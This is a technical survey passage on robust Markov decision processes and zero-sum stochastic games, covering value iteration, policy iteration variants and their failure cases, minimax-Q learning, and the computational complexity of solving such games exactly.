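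Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which Ada chooses between a risky and a steady action, each leading to either a good state worth 10 or a bad state worth 0. The steady action reaches the good state with probability 0.7. For the risky action, she knows only that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. If she uses the midpoint, 0.75, the risky action is worth 7.5 and the steady one 7.0, so she chooses the risky one. If Ben picks the probability to hurt her, he chooses 0.6, which makes the risky action worth only 6.0, so she chooses the steady one. Discounting at 0.9 reduces the values in Ben's case to 5.4 for the risky action and 6.3 for the steady one, so her choice stays the same.

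Suppose first that Ben sees Ada's action before he picks the probabilities. This is a turn-based game. From state s, Ada's action a leads to an intermediate state (s,a), where Ben chooses the distribution of the next state from the allowed set 𝒫(s,a). Each original round now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ, with the rewards rescaled to match. In terms of the original states, the update is

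(Tv)(s) = max_a min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The maximum is over single actions, so Ada has an optimal deterministic policy.

If Ben must commit before he sees her action, the two players in effect choose simultaneously. In Garrido-Merchán's example, Ben would still set the risky action's probability to 0.6, because doing so doesn't restrict what he can choose for the steady action. Whenever each state and action has its own uncertainty set, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity, Ben can decide in advance how to respond to each action.

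Commitment matters when the probabilities for different actions are linked. We can picture an example of Grand-Clément's as two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked in each round. Ada tries one. If it opens, she earns 1 in every later round, plus 1 immediately if it is the second door. If it stays shut, she earns nothing that round and tries again in the next. With γ = 1/2, getting through the first door is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. Ben chooses the probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1, that the first door is the unlocked one.

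If Ben could see which door Ada tries, he would lock it every time and she would earn 0. If he must choose q without seeing her choice, she still guarantees herself only 0 by always trying the same door. But if she tries the first door with probability x, she gets 2x/(1 + x) when q = 1 and 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when q = 0. These are equal at x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, where she guarantees herself about 0.85. Her optimal probability is irrational because her choice and Ben's jointly determine whether she moves on, so the product of strategy and value appears again.

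Grand-Clément proves that if the probabilities Ben can choose from in a state form a convex set of dimension k, Ada needs to mix at most k + 1 actions there. When k = 0, the probabilities are fixed and she needs only one action, as in any MDP. In the doors example, q is the only free number, so k = 1, and she needs two actions.

(Garrido-Merchán points out a practical consequence for reinforcement learning, where researchers sometimes train an agent against a learned adversary. Whether the agent should end up deterministic or randomised can depend on whether the adversary's network receives the agent's action as an input.)

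The game also differs from a robust MDP in that the opponent can choose again in every round, while the adversary in a robust MDP fixes the probabilities once. Grand-Clément shows that this makes no difference if the uncertainty set is compact and convex and the adversary can choose separately in each state. The adversary then has an optimal stationary strategy, which amounts to one fixed choice of probabilities.

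Convexity is necessary in the doors example. If Ben had to fix q once, at either 0 or 1, Ada could try the first door and, if it stayed shut, use the second in the next round. She would earn 1 whichever value he chose, because the second door's payoff of 2 comes a round later and counts half. If Ben can choose intermediate values, he can fix q at about 0.73, and Ada then earns at most 0.85, even if her strategy uses memory.

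An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it allows separate choices in each state. Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact convex uncertainty set, the fixed point of the update gives the correct worst-case reward for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. Without s-rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

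### Exact policy iteration for robust MDPs

Policy iteration for an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP alternates between two steps. The first step fixes Ada's policy and finds the transition probabilities that are worst for it. Only Ben has a choice in this step, so he faces an MDP, known in the literature as a robust Markov chain. The second step switches Ada, in each state, to the action whose worst case is best under the values computed in the first step.

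The result of Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick for turn-based games does not establish the running-time bound that Behzadian and colleagues claimed in 2021 for L_∞ uncertainty sets, in which each transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*. The known translation into a turn-based game gives Ben one action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. With 20 possible next states, a set can have 184,756 corners.

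An algorithm can still find the worst corner easily by sorting the next states by value and shifting as much probability as the set allows from the best to the worst. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues used this step to prove that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular L_∞ sets when the discount factor is fixed. Their result generalises the earlier theorem because every turn-based game can be written as a robust MDP of this kind.

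Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, went further under the same two assumptions. For any compact uncertainty sets, with n states and m actions, policy iteration needs at most

O( nm log(1 − γ) / log γ )

iterations, each of which solves one robust Markov chain. The ratio of logarithms is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99, which is why the discount factor has to be fixed. The total running time then depends on how hard the chains are. They proved that policy iteration solves the chains in strongly polynomial time for L_∞ sets and for L_1 sets, which limit the sum of the absolute differences from the estimates.

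The other L_p sets, for whole numbers p above 1, are curved. For p = 2 the set is a ball, and the worst average of the next states' values over it generally involves a square root. Values can therefore be irrational even though Ben sees Ada's action and neither player needs to randomise. Comparing such a value with a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the square-root case has been an open question since 1976.

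## Algorithms for zero-sum games and where they fail

The standard algorithms approximate the value of a zero-sum stochastic game because the value can be irrational. They take as input the rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ, a tolerance ε and an initial guess v. In each round, they solve the stage games built from the current guess and use the solutions to form the next guess. They return a list of values and a stationary strategy for each player.

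The algorithms differ in how they use the stage-game solutions, and Raghavan's matching game illustrates the difference. Ada receives 3 if both players choose First and 1 if both choose Second, and play continues after either match. A mismatch pays nothing and ends play. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, the game is worth about 1.070368 to Ada.

### Value iteration

Value iteration replaces v by Tv, where T is the Shapley operator, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Suppose no reward exceeds M in absolute value. Then no state's value exceeds M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible error of a first guess of zero. After k rounds the error is at most γ^k M/(1 − γ), and this is no more than ε once

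k ≥ ln( M / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / ln(1/γ).

The bound is exact for a game in which Ben pays M in every round whatever the players do. When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ). For M = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| γ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 8 | 66 | 917 | 11,508 |

An algorithm must produce good strategies as well as accurate values. It can check the strategies using the Bellman residual, Tv − v, which it can compute without knowing the true values. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) prove in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that if the residual is at most ψ in every state, optimal strategies for the stage games built from v form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2γψ/(1 − γ). If the values start at zero, the residual is at most γ^k M after k rounds. At γ = 0.99, 985 rounds guarantee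 a 0.01-equilibrium, only 68 more than the values alone required.

For a family of successive approximation methods, van der Wal's *The method of successive approximations for the discounted Markov game* gives a two-sided form of the stopping rule based on the largest change in an update. If an update raises every state's value by at least c and at most C, the true values lie between γc/(1 − γ) and γC/(1 − γ) above the new ones. In Raghavan's game, the third update raises the value from 0.977 to 1.043 and leaves the end state at 0, so the game's value must lie between 1.043 and 1.110.

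Value iteration always converges, but it can be slow because it solves a linear program in every state, uses the resulting strategies for only one round of play, and then discards them.

### Hoffman and Karp: solve the opponent's MDP

*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (Hoffman and Karp, 1966) extends Howard's policy iteration to two players, so that each set of stage games produces more progress. Ada commits for all future rounds to the strategy she finds in the stage games. Ben then faces an MDP, which the algorithm solves exactly. The payoffs of his best reply become the next guess, which gives new stage games and a new strategy for Ada.

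In Raghavan's game, with a first guess of 0, Ada plays First with probability 1/4. She gets 0.857 if Ben always answers with First and 1.2 if he always answers with Second. Ben chooses First, which gives her less, so the next guess is 0.857, compared with only 0.75 under value iteration. The next two rounds give 1.034 and 1.065.

From then on the guesses never fall. Let v be the payoff that Ada's current strategy guarantees against Ben's best reply. In the stage game built from v at each state s, that strategy guarantees exactly v(s), while an optimal stage-game strategy guarantees (Tv)(s), so Tv ≥ v. If Ada plays the optimal stage-game strategy for one round and then returns to her current strategy, she guarantees at least Tv. Playing it for two rounds before returning guarantees no less, because a higher continuation value never lowers a stage payoff. The same holds for each further round,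 so playing it forever also guarantees at least Tv. No strategy guarantees her more than the value of the game, v*, so the new guess lies between Tv and v*. Each iteration therefore gets at least as close to v* as a step of value iteration from v would, and multiplies the error by at most γ.

Any MDP method, including policy iteration and linear programming, can solve the inner problem. Only the step that computes Ada's next strategy requires solving matrix games. Robust policy iteration is the same algorithm, with Ben choosing the transition probabilities.

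If Ada needs only pure strategies, as in a turn-based game, the algorithm also stops after finitely many rounds. She has finitely many pure strategies, and the algorithm never repeats one because the values strictly rise. She has infinitely many randomised strategies, so when she needs those the algorithm may approach the value without reaching it. In Raghavan's game, each round reduces the error to about a sixth of its previous size.

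(Hoffman and Karp wrote about average payoffs in games that never end. Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues (2012), in *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff*, credit Denardo's independent work of 1967 with the discounted version. The average-payoff version needs every pair of strategies to lead from any state to any other eventually. Without that condition a round may leave the average payoff unchanged, and the algorithm can cycle. Discounting removes this problem.)

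The drawback is that every round requires solving a whole MDP. *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (Bertsekas, 2021) describes a compromise by van der Wal, which runs only a limited number of value-iteration updates on Ben's MDP. With one update, the method is Shapley's value iteration, and as the number of updates grows, it approaches Hoffman and Karp's method.

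### Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak: fix both strategies

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation*, avoided the inner MDP. Their method takes both players' optimal strategies from the stage games and computes the payoffs that would result if both used them forever. This requires solving only one system of linear equations, as in Howard's policy iteration for a single player.

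The gain in Raghavan's game is striking. All three methods start from 0:

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750000 | 0.857143 | 1.090909 |
| 2 | 0.976974 | 1.034483 | 1.070372 |
| 3 | 1.043318 | 1.064516 | 1.070368 |

The method is fast because it is Newton's method for making the Bellman residual zero. Newton's method replaces a curved function by its linear approximation at the current guess, solves the linear problem, and repeats. Suppose the stage games built from v have unique optimal strategies x and y. Let r_xy be the expected rewards and P_xy the transition probabilities when the players use them. If v changes slightly, x and y change too, but that has no first-order effect on the stage-game values, because each strategy is already optimal against the other. Near v, the Shapley operator is therefore approximately the linear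 function

w ↦ r_xy + γ P_xy w.

Its fixed point satisfies w = r_xy + γ P_xy w, which is the system of equations for the payoffs of x and y. Near a solution where T is smooth, each Newton error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. In the table, an error of 0.02 falls to 0.000005, and the third round's error is less than a trillionth.

Newton's method can also overshoot. In an MDP the operator takes a maximum of linear functions, so its graph bends only upwards, and the Newton steps improve the strategy every time. In a game the opponent's minimum can bend the graph downwards as well. Bertsekas sketches how the method can then jump back and forth between two pairs of strategies. The following game, with γ = 0.75, behaves that way:

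| | Stop | Go on |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Ada pays 1, play continues | Ada pays 1, play continues |
| Wait | nobody pays, play ends | Ben pays 1, play continues |

Its value is 0, because Ada can wait and Ben can stop. Suppose the first guess is 4, the most Ada could earn. Paying 1 to continue then seems worth 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2 to Ada, so she pays. But if she pays 1 in every round, the next guess is −1/(1 − 0.75) = −4. Now continuing looks so bad for Ada that Ben pays 1 to continue. If he does so in every round, the next guess is 4 again.

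Both players respond correctly to the current guess, but the evaluation then fixes those responses for every future round. Any first guess above 4/3 or below −4/3 leads to this cycle. Hoffman and Karp's method avoids it because, when Ada waits, the algorithm computes Ben's best reply, which is to stop. Value iteration also avoids it, with guesses that go from 4 to 2 to 0.5 to 0.

Van der Wal published a game with such a cycle in 1978, contradicting an earlier convergence proof. Researchers kept working on the method because it is much faster when it converges, as Bertsekas reports from computational studies of the 1980s and 1990s.

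### Filar and Tolwinski: shorten the step

In 1991 Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed keeping the direction of the Newton step but choosing its length. Their algorithm measures progress by the sum of the squared Bellman residuals over all states. It tries the full Newton step first, and if the sum does not fall by enough, it repeatedly shortens the step by a fixed factor, such as one half, until it does. In the game above, the full step from 4 to −4 leaves the squared residual at 4, but half the step lands on the solution, 0.

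Filar and Tolwinski published a proof that the algorithm converges. The proof assumes that some short enough step always reduces the residual, and an algorithm that reduces the residual at every step cannot cycle. Pérolat and colleagues pointed out the gap in 2016 but still expected the algorithm to work. Badger and colleagues found a three-state game in which it fails.

Ada has no choices in their game. At a fork, she pays Ben √2/2, about 0.707, and he sends play either to a good state, where she earns 1/2 every round, or to a bad one, where she loses 1/2 every round. With a discount factor of 0.6, the good and bad states are worth 1.25 and −1.25 to Ada. Ben should choose the bad state, so the fork is worth −0.707 − 0.6 × 1.25, or about −1.457, to her.

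A first guess of zero makes Ben's two choices equally good. Suppose the solver breaks the tie by choosing the good state. The fork then seems to be worth 0.043, so the Newton step points from (0, 0, 0) to (0.043, −1.25, 1.25), listing the fork, the bad state and the good state in that order. After a fraction α of this step, however small, the bad state has a lower value than the good one, and Ben's optimal choice changes. The residual at the fork grows in size from 0.707 to 0.707 + 0.793α, while each of the other two shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − α). The sum of squares is

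1 + 0.121α + 1.129α²,

which exceeds its starting value of 1 for every positive α. The algorithm therefore keeps shortening its step forever and never leaves its first guess.

The rule rejects the full Newton step. That step would have given the exact values of the good and bad states, and the next round would have solved the game. Only Ben has a choice, so the game is an MDP, and ordinary policy iteration solves it.

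The failure depends on how the solver broke the tie; the other choice would have reached the solution in the first step. Filar and Tolwinski's theorem also prescribes a different start, with every state's guess equal to the largest absolute reward. But Badger and colleagues, in a longer 2025 version of their paper, give a similar game in which the algorithm is stuck at that start too. They suspect that the search could also approach a tie in ever smaller steps without starting at one, but they do not construct such a game.

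### A test before accepting the Newton step

Badger and colleagues' replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), computes the same Newton point u but accepts it only if its largest residual is at most γ times that of the current guess v. If u fails, RCPI has two ways to proceed. It can apply Shapley updates to u until the residual is small enough, provided that a preset number m of updates is certain to suffice. Otherwise it discards u and takes one ordinary step of value iteration from v. (The published algorithm also makes allowance for small errors in solving the stage games.)

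Either way, each round multiplies the largest residual by at most γ, so the worst-case bound on the number of rounds for value iteration also holds for RCPI. The Shapley operator is a contraction in the largest difference over the states, so a value-iteration step always reduces the largest residual, but not necessarily the sum of squared residuals.

With m = 0, RCPI solves both examples. In the game with the cycle, it starts at 4 and rejects −4 because the residual there is still 2, above the limit of 1.5. Two steps of value iteration lead to 0.5, and the Newton point from there is 0, the exact value. At the fork, one step of value iteration breaks the tie by giving the bad state a lower value than the good one, and the next Newton point is exact.

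Badger and colleagues timed the algorithms on randomly generated games and on robust versions of three standard MDPs: managing an inventory, a gambler betting towards a target, and moving across a windy grid. The median times in seconds for the larger problems, with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, were:

| | Random games | Inventory | Gambler | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 253.0 | 23,629.6 | 106.6 | 145.2 |
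| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 2.3 | 87.2 | 54.3 | 23.6 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 2.4 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 23.3 |
| RCPI, m = 0 | 2.3 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 23.7 |
| RCPI, m unlimited | 2.3 | 84.8 | 54.3 | 23.7 |

RCPI is between 2 and about 280 times as fast as value iteration here, a less uniform speedup than the "several orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. It is about as fast as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method, so its advantage over that method is that it is guaranteed to converge. This matters in practice because the older method got stuck in a cycle in some of the inventory problems, which a median does not show.

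Value iteration suits the gambler's problem because each update propagates the effect of the reward at the target back by only one bet. Until that effect reaches the earlier states, evaluating the gambler's strategy exactly is wasted effort.

Hoffman and Karp's method was too slow for the larger problems. On the smaller random games, its median time was 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for RCPI and 3.4 for value iteration. But on the smaller gambler's problems, it took 14.4 seconds, while value iteration took 8.7.

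Other repairs give up some of the speed of Newton's method or change the problem it works on. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) follows each Shapley update with a fixed number of updates that hold both strategies constant and so need less computation. It proves convergence for suitable choices of that number. The method took 1.0 second on the smaller random games. Bertsekas lets the players choose alternately and keeps a separate value function for each. His proof relies on a contraction, so the strategies do not have to improve in every round.

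### Learning without a model

All of these algorithms need the rewards and transition probabilities. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, learns from play instead. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) of what Ada can expect if the players choose a and b in state s and play optimally afterwards. When she observes a reward r and a next state s′, she updates the estimate for the actions just played:

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ val(Q(s′, ·, ·)) ],

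where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is a random sample of one entry of a stage game, so minimax-Q is value iteration with samples in place of exact expectations. Ordinary Q-learning, the single-player method, keeps estimates only for Ada's own actions and takes a maximum instead of val.

Littman compared minimax-Q with Q-learning in a simulated soccer game on a small grid. He froze each learned strategy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The Q-learning strategies were deterministic and lost every game against such an opponent, while the minimax-Q strategies still won more than a third of theirs.

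Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. Every combination of state and actions must occur infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Ben doesn't have to play well for Ada to learn the values, as long as he keeps trying all his actions. Beyond these conditions, the proof relies only on val being non-expansive. Nash-Q, the analogous method for general-sum games, lacks this property because it replaces val with equilibrium payoffs.

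Convergence in the limit does not say how much data Ada needs. Kaiqing Zhang, Sham Kakade, Tamer Başar and Lin Yang answered that question in 2020 for a learner with a simulator, which can draw a next state for any state and pair of actions. Their method samples every combination equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated game with a planning algorithm. With S states and A and B actions for the two players, it finds the game's value to within ε from about

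S·A·B / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. No method that chooses its samples without knowing the rewards can do substantially better. For methods that do know the rewards, the best lower bound in the paper has A + B in place of A·B.

Ada and Ben can even learn separately. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) cites several algorithms with proven guarantees for zero-sum games in which each player learns only from its own feedback and never sees the other's strategy or value estimates.

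## How exactly and how fast zero-sum games can be solved

The worst-case bounds for value iteration and related faster algorithms all grow with 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies these bounds by more than ten but adds only one digit to the description of the game. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, with every number written out in digits. Value iteration does not run in polynomial time, since it can take about 10^52 rounds to get within 0.01 of the value when γ has fifty nines after the decimal point and rewards are at most 1. How much better an algorithm can do depends on whether there is one player, two players who choose in different states, or two players who choose at the same time.

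### One player

An MDP can be written as a linear program, which Ye (2023) traces to three separate papers of 1960. If the MDP's data are rational, its optimal values are rational too. Linear programs have been solvable in polynomial time since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, so a discount factor with fifty nines after the decimal point adds only the work of handling fifty digits.

That bound is only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers slow each arithmetic operation and also increase the number of operations the ellipsoid method performs. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For decades nobody knew whether linear programming had such an algorithm, and researchers could settle the question only for special cases of MDPs.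 Ye's bound for policy iteration needs a fixed discount factor. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012) covers every discount factor, but only for MDPs without random transitions.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI published on November 24, 2026. An MDP with n states and m actions in total can be written as a linear program with n variables and m constraints, where the discount factor γ affects only the coefficients. It can therefore be solved exactly in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in n and m, whatever the value of γ. This settles the question that Littman and colleagues left open in 1995. The same bound now holds for zero-sum games that reduce to a linear program, such as those in which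 one player controls the transitions.

(OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. As a result, no simplex method that moves only along edges from corner to corner can be polynomial for every linear program. This particular obstacle doesn't affect MDPs. The corners of the dual program correspond to deterministic stationary strategies, and changing the action in one state at a time leads from any such strategy to any other in at most n steps. Finding a short route is harder, and some MDPs defeat even randomised rules for choosing the next step.)

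### Two players who choose in different states

The linear program for MDPs doesn't carry over to turn-based games. For these, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that policy iteration needs at most

O( (m/(1−γ)) log(n/(1−γ)) )

iterations, and Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations*, improved the best strongly polynomial bound for a fixed discount factor by a logarithmic factor. The bound is still exponential in the number of nines in γ.

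Researchers usually study this problem using simple stochastic games, which have no discounting and which Anne Condon analysed in 1992. In these games, a token moves around a graph. Ada chooses the next position in some places, Ben chooses it in others, and the move is random in the rest. Ada wants the token to reach a target, and Ben wants to prevent that. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would yield one for turn-based games with discounted rewards or long-run average rewards, and vice versa.

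A one-player example shows why games without discounting resemble games with γ very close to 1. Suppose Ada can either earn 1 in every round or wait. While she waits she earns nothing, but in each round she has probability p of moving to a state where she will earn 2 in every later round. Waiting gives her a long-run average of 2 rather than 1, but with discounting it is better only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + p). If p is one in a million, γ must exceed about 0.999999, and it needs another nine each time p becomes ten times smaller.

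Condon's games are among the rare problems for which both a "yes" and a "no" answer have short proofs, which puts them in both NP and coNP. If Ada can reach the target with probability at least 1/2, her optimal strategy proves it, because anyone can check the claim by holding that strategy fixed and solving Ben's MDP. If she can't, Ben's optimal strategy proves that, and the check is to solve Ada's MDP. Problems in both NP and coNP often have polynomial-time algorithms, but all the deterministic algorithms for these games that Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues knew of in 2023 took exponential time in the worst case.

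In 2026 that changed quickly. On October 5, OpenAI published an algorithm that finds the states with nonnegative value in a turn-based game with long-run average rewards. Subtracting a threshold from every reward turns this into a test against any threshold. For an input of length L, the algorithm takes

2^O((log L)²)

steps, a quasi-polynomial bound. Ignoring the constant, this is L raised to the power log L, so the exponent is 10 when L is about a thousand and 20 when it is about a million. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it in a family of related algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which an unreleased OpenAI model produced.

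*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds exact values and optimal strategies for both players. On a game graph of size N with k states where chance decides the next state, it takes N^O(2^k) arithmetic operations, so it is strongly polynomial for any fixed k.

When k = 0, the algorithm keeps one strategy for each player. From each state, Ada's strategy guarantees her at least some payoff and Ben's limits her to at most some payoff, so the true value lies between these two bounds. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the bounds. Halving alone might never bring the gap to zero, but the possible gaps are limited because a pair of deterministic strategies in a game without chance produces a path that ends in a cycle. This restricts the payoffs so much that all possible positive gaps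 lie in a polynomial number of size ranges. The gap can be halved only polynomially many times within each range, so it reaches exactly zero after polynomially many rounds.

The algorithm then adds random states one at a time. Suppose that γ = 0.8 and that a random state leads, with equal probability, to the end of the game or to a state where Ada chooses. There she can take 3 and end the game, or take 1 and return to the random state. Let x be the random state's value. The algorithm runs with x as an unknown until it must compare 3 with 1 + 0.8x, which depends on whether x exceeds 2.5. It then tests x = 2.5. With that value, Ada's state is worth 3, so the random state is worth 0.8 × ½ × 3 = 1.2. Since 1.2 is below 2.5, the true x is also below 2.5, because raising the assumed value always raises the computed value by less. Ada should therefore take the 3, which makes x equal to 1.2.

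Each such comparison can require a complete run of the algorithm for games with one fewer random state. Adding a random state therefore roughly squares the running time, so k random states multiply the exponent of the running time by 2^k, or 1,024 when k is ten.

The case k = 0 was itself a famous problem, and the October 2026 paper *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* still called it a major open question. That paper proved the weaker guarantee that a version of policy iteration takes polynomial time on average under small random changes to the input. The new algorithm also solves parity games in polynomial time, because they reduce to deterministic mean-payoff games. Through parity games, it also covers model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for specifying how programs should behave.

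Kalai's post of November 28 lists a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in turn-based (perfect-information) zero-sum stochastic games with any number of random states. This resolves Condon's problem, although *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), from the same month, still describes it as open.

### Finding the fixed point without iterating

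Another approach to a polynomial-time algorithm uses the Shapley operator T, and it also helps when players choose simultaneously. It uses the operator's updates to locate the fixed point without iterating the operator until it converges.

With a single state this is easy. If T raises a guess, the true value is higher than the guess, and if T lowers it, the true value is lower. Applying T to the midpoint of an interval that contains the value therefore halves the interval. If γ is 0.99...9, with fifty nines, and rewards are between 0 and 1, about 173 updates narrow the interval to 0.01, whereas value iteration needs about 10^52 rounds.

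With several states, the direction of an update doesn't reliably show whether a guess is too high or too low. Garrido-Merchán's two alternating matrix games have values 4.74 and 5.26. If the guesses are 4 and 0, the update lowers the first from 4 to 0.9 × 0 = 0, although it was already too low. It correctly raises the second from 0 to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The direction is always right in the state where the guess is furthest from the true value, because if the error there is D, the updated value is within γD of the true value. But which state that is isn't known while the algorithm runs.

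Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that a polynomial number of updates is enough, but choosing the points at which to compute them took exponential time. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first method whose total running time is less than exponential, which also gave the first deterministic algorithm with such a running time for Condon's games.

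Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduced the time to quasi-polynomial. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point, with one dimension for each state. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in every dimension inward by an eighth of the cube's width. At least one of the two moves always keeps the fixed point inside the cube. To find out which, the algorithm splits the states into two groups, solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each, and compares the results. This test identifies a face reliably only when the fixed point almost touches it. To get a reliable answer at larger distances, the algorithm repeats the test at many points and takes a weighted majority vote, a machine learning technique called boosting.

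Soleymani and Farina point out that a polynomial-time method would solve Condon's games exactly and approximate the values of Shapley's simultaneous-move games. Lu and colleagues prove a lemma that provides such a method, but they use it only as a step towards games without chance and do not state its wider consequence. The method works for every update that is non-expansive when distance is measured as the largest difference in any state. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the number of digits of accuracy, and for a contraction also in the number of digits of 1 − γ.

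The method adapts a construction from OpenAI's paper on linear programming. It keeps a large pool of weighted rules, each based on guesses about the true values of a few states, and uses the weights to choose where to compute the next update. Rules that fit the observed directions gain weight. The pool is far too large to list, but rules with the same record can share one entry.

For a turn-based game, a close enough approximation determines the exact values, because they are fractions whose denominators have a limited number of digits. In a game with simultaneous choices, linear programming computes each update in polynomial time. An algorithm can therefore approximate the values to any number of digits in polynomial time, even when γ is part of the input. This result has no practical use so far. The bound on the number of updates in Lu and colleagues' proof grows like the 60th power of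 the number of states, so for ten states it exceeds 10^60. Policy iteration and value iteration are still the better choices for solving a game in practice.

### Exact values when both players choose at once

Simultaneous choices can make a value irrational, as in the matching game worth (√17 − 3)/2, so an algorithm can't always write the value exactly in digits. It can instead return a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and an interval that contains exactly one of its roots, such as v² + 3v − 2 and the interval from 0 to 1 for the matching game. But if the value of one game appears as a payoff in the next, n games can produce n nested square roots, and the lowest-degree polynomial for the result can have degree 2^n.

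Even a yes-or-no question about an exact value can be hard. The square-root-sum problem gives whole numbers d_1, …, d_n and t and asks whether

√d_1 + √d_2 + … + √d_n ≥ t.

A computer can calculate each square root to any number of digits, but we need to know how many are enough to compare the sum with a whole number. For example, √9999 + √10001 is about 199.99999975, which rounds to 200 at six decimal places. With more roots, the sum may come much closer to a whole number. Nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough. Asadi and Chatterjee note that it is not even known whether the problem is in NP, so a correct "yes" might not always have a short proof.

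A stochastic game can encode this problem. Take γ = 1/2 and change the payments in the matching game. If both players choose First, Ada receives 3/4 and play continues with probability 1/2. If both choose Second, she receives 1 and play ends. A mismatch pays nothing and ends play. The value satisfies

v = (3/4 + v/4) / (7/4 + v/4), or v² + 6v − 3 = 0,

so v = 2√3 − 3, which is about 0.464.

A similar game exists for any whole number d. Choose a fraction q for which c = d/q² lies between 1/2 and 1. Let a match on First pay c, and let play continue after it with probability 2(1 − c). The value is then

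(q√d − d) / (q² − d),

which is a rational multiple of √d minus a rational number. With d = 3 and q = 2, this is the game above. With d = 2 and q = 3/2, the value is 6√2 − 8.

Now add a starting state where nobody has a choice, and let chance send the players to one of these games. The probabilities can cancel the different multiples of the roots. If the game for √2 follows with probability 1/4 and the game for √3 with probability 3/4, the starting state is worth

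½ [ ¼ (6√2 − 8) + ¾ (2√3 − 3) ] = 0.75 (√2 + √3) − 2.125.

So √2 + √3 is at least 3 exactly when the value of this state is at least 1/8. The construction works for any list of whole numbers, with one small game for each number. A polynomial-time algorithm for comparing the exact value of a stochastic game with a threshold would therefore solve the square-root-sum problem. Etessami and Yannakakis proved this kind of hardness in 2008 for simultaneous-move games in which one player tries to reach a target.

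This doesn't rule out fast approximation. If the starting state's value agrees with 1/8 to a million digits, an algorithm can compute all of those digits without settling whether the value is at least 1/8. MDPs and turn-based games avoid this difficulty because their values are fractions with short denominators, and two different fractions of that kind can't be extremely close together.

### Long-run average payoff

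When players care about the average reward over an infinite number of rounds, early rewards no longer matter. The contraction behind Shapley's theorem disappears, and with simultaneous choices an optimal strategy may not exist. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Ada chooses a row and Ben a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
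| Go on | 0, play continues | 1, play continues |

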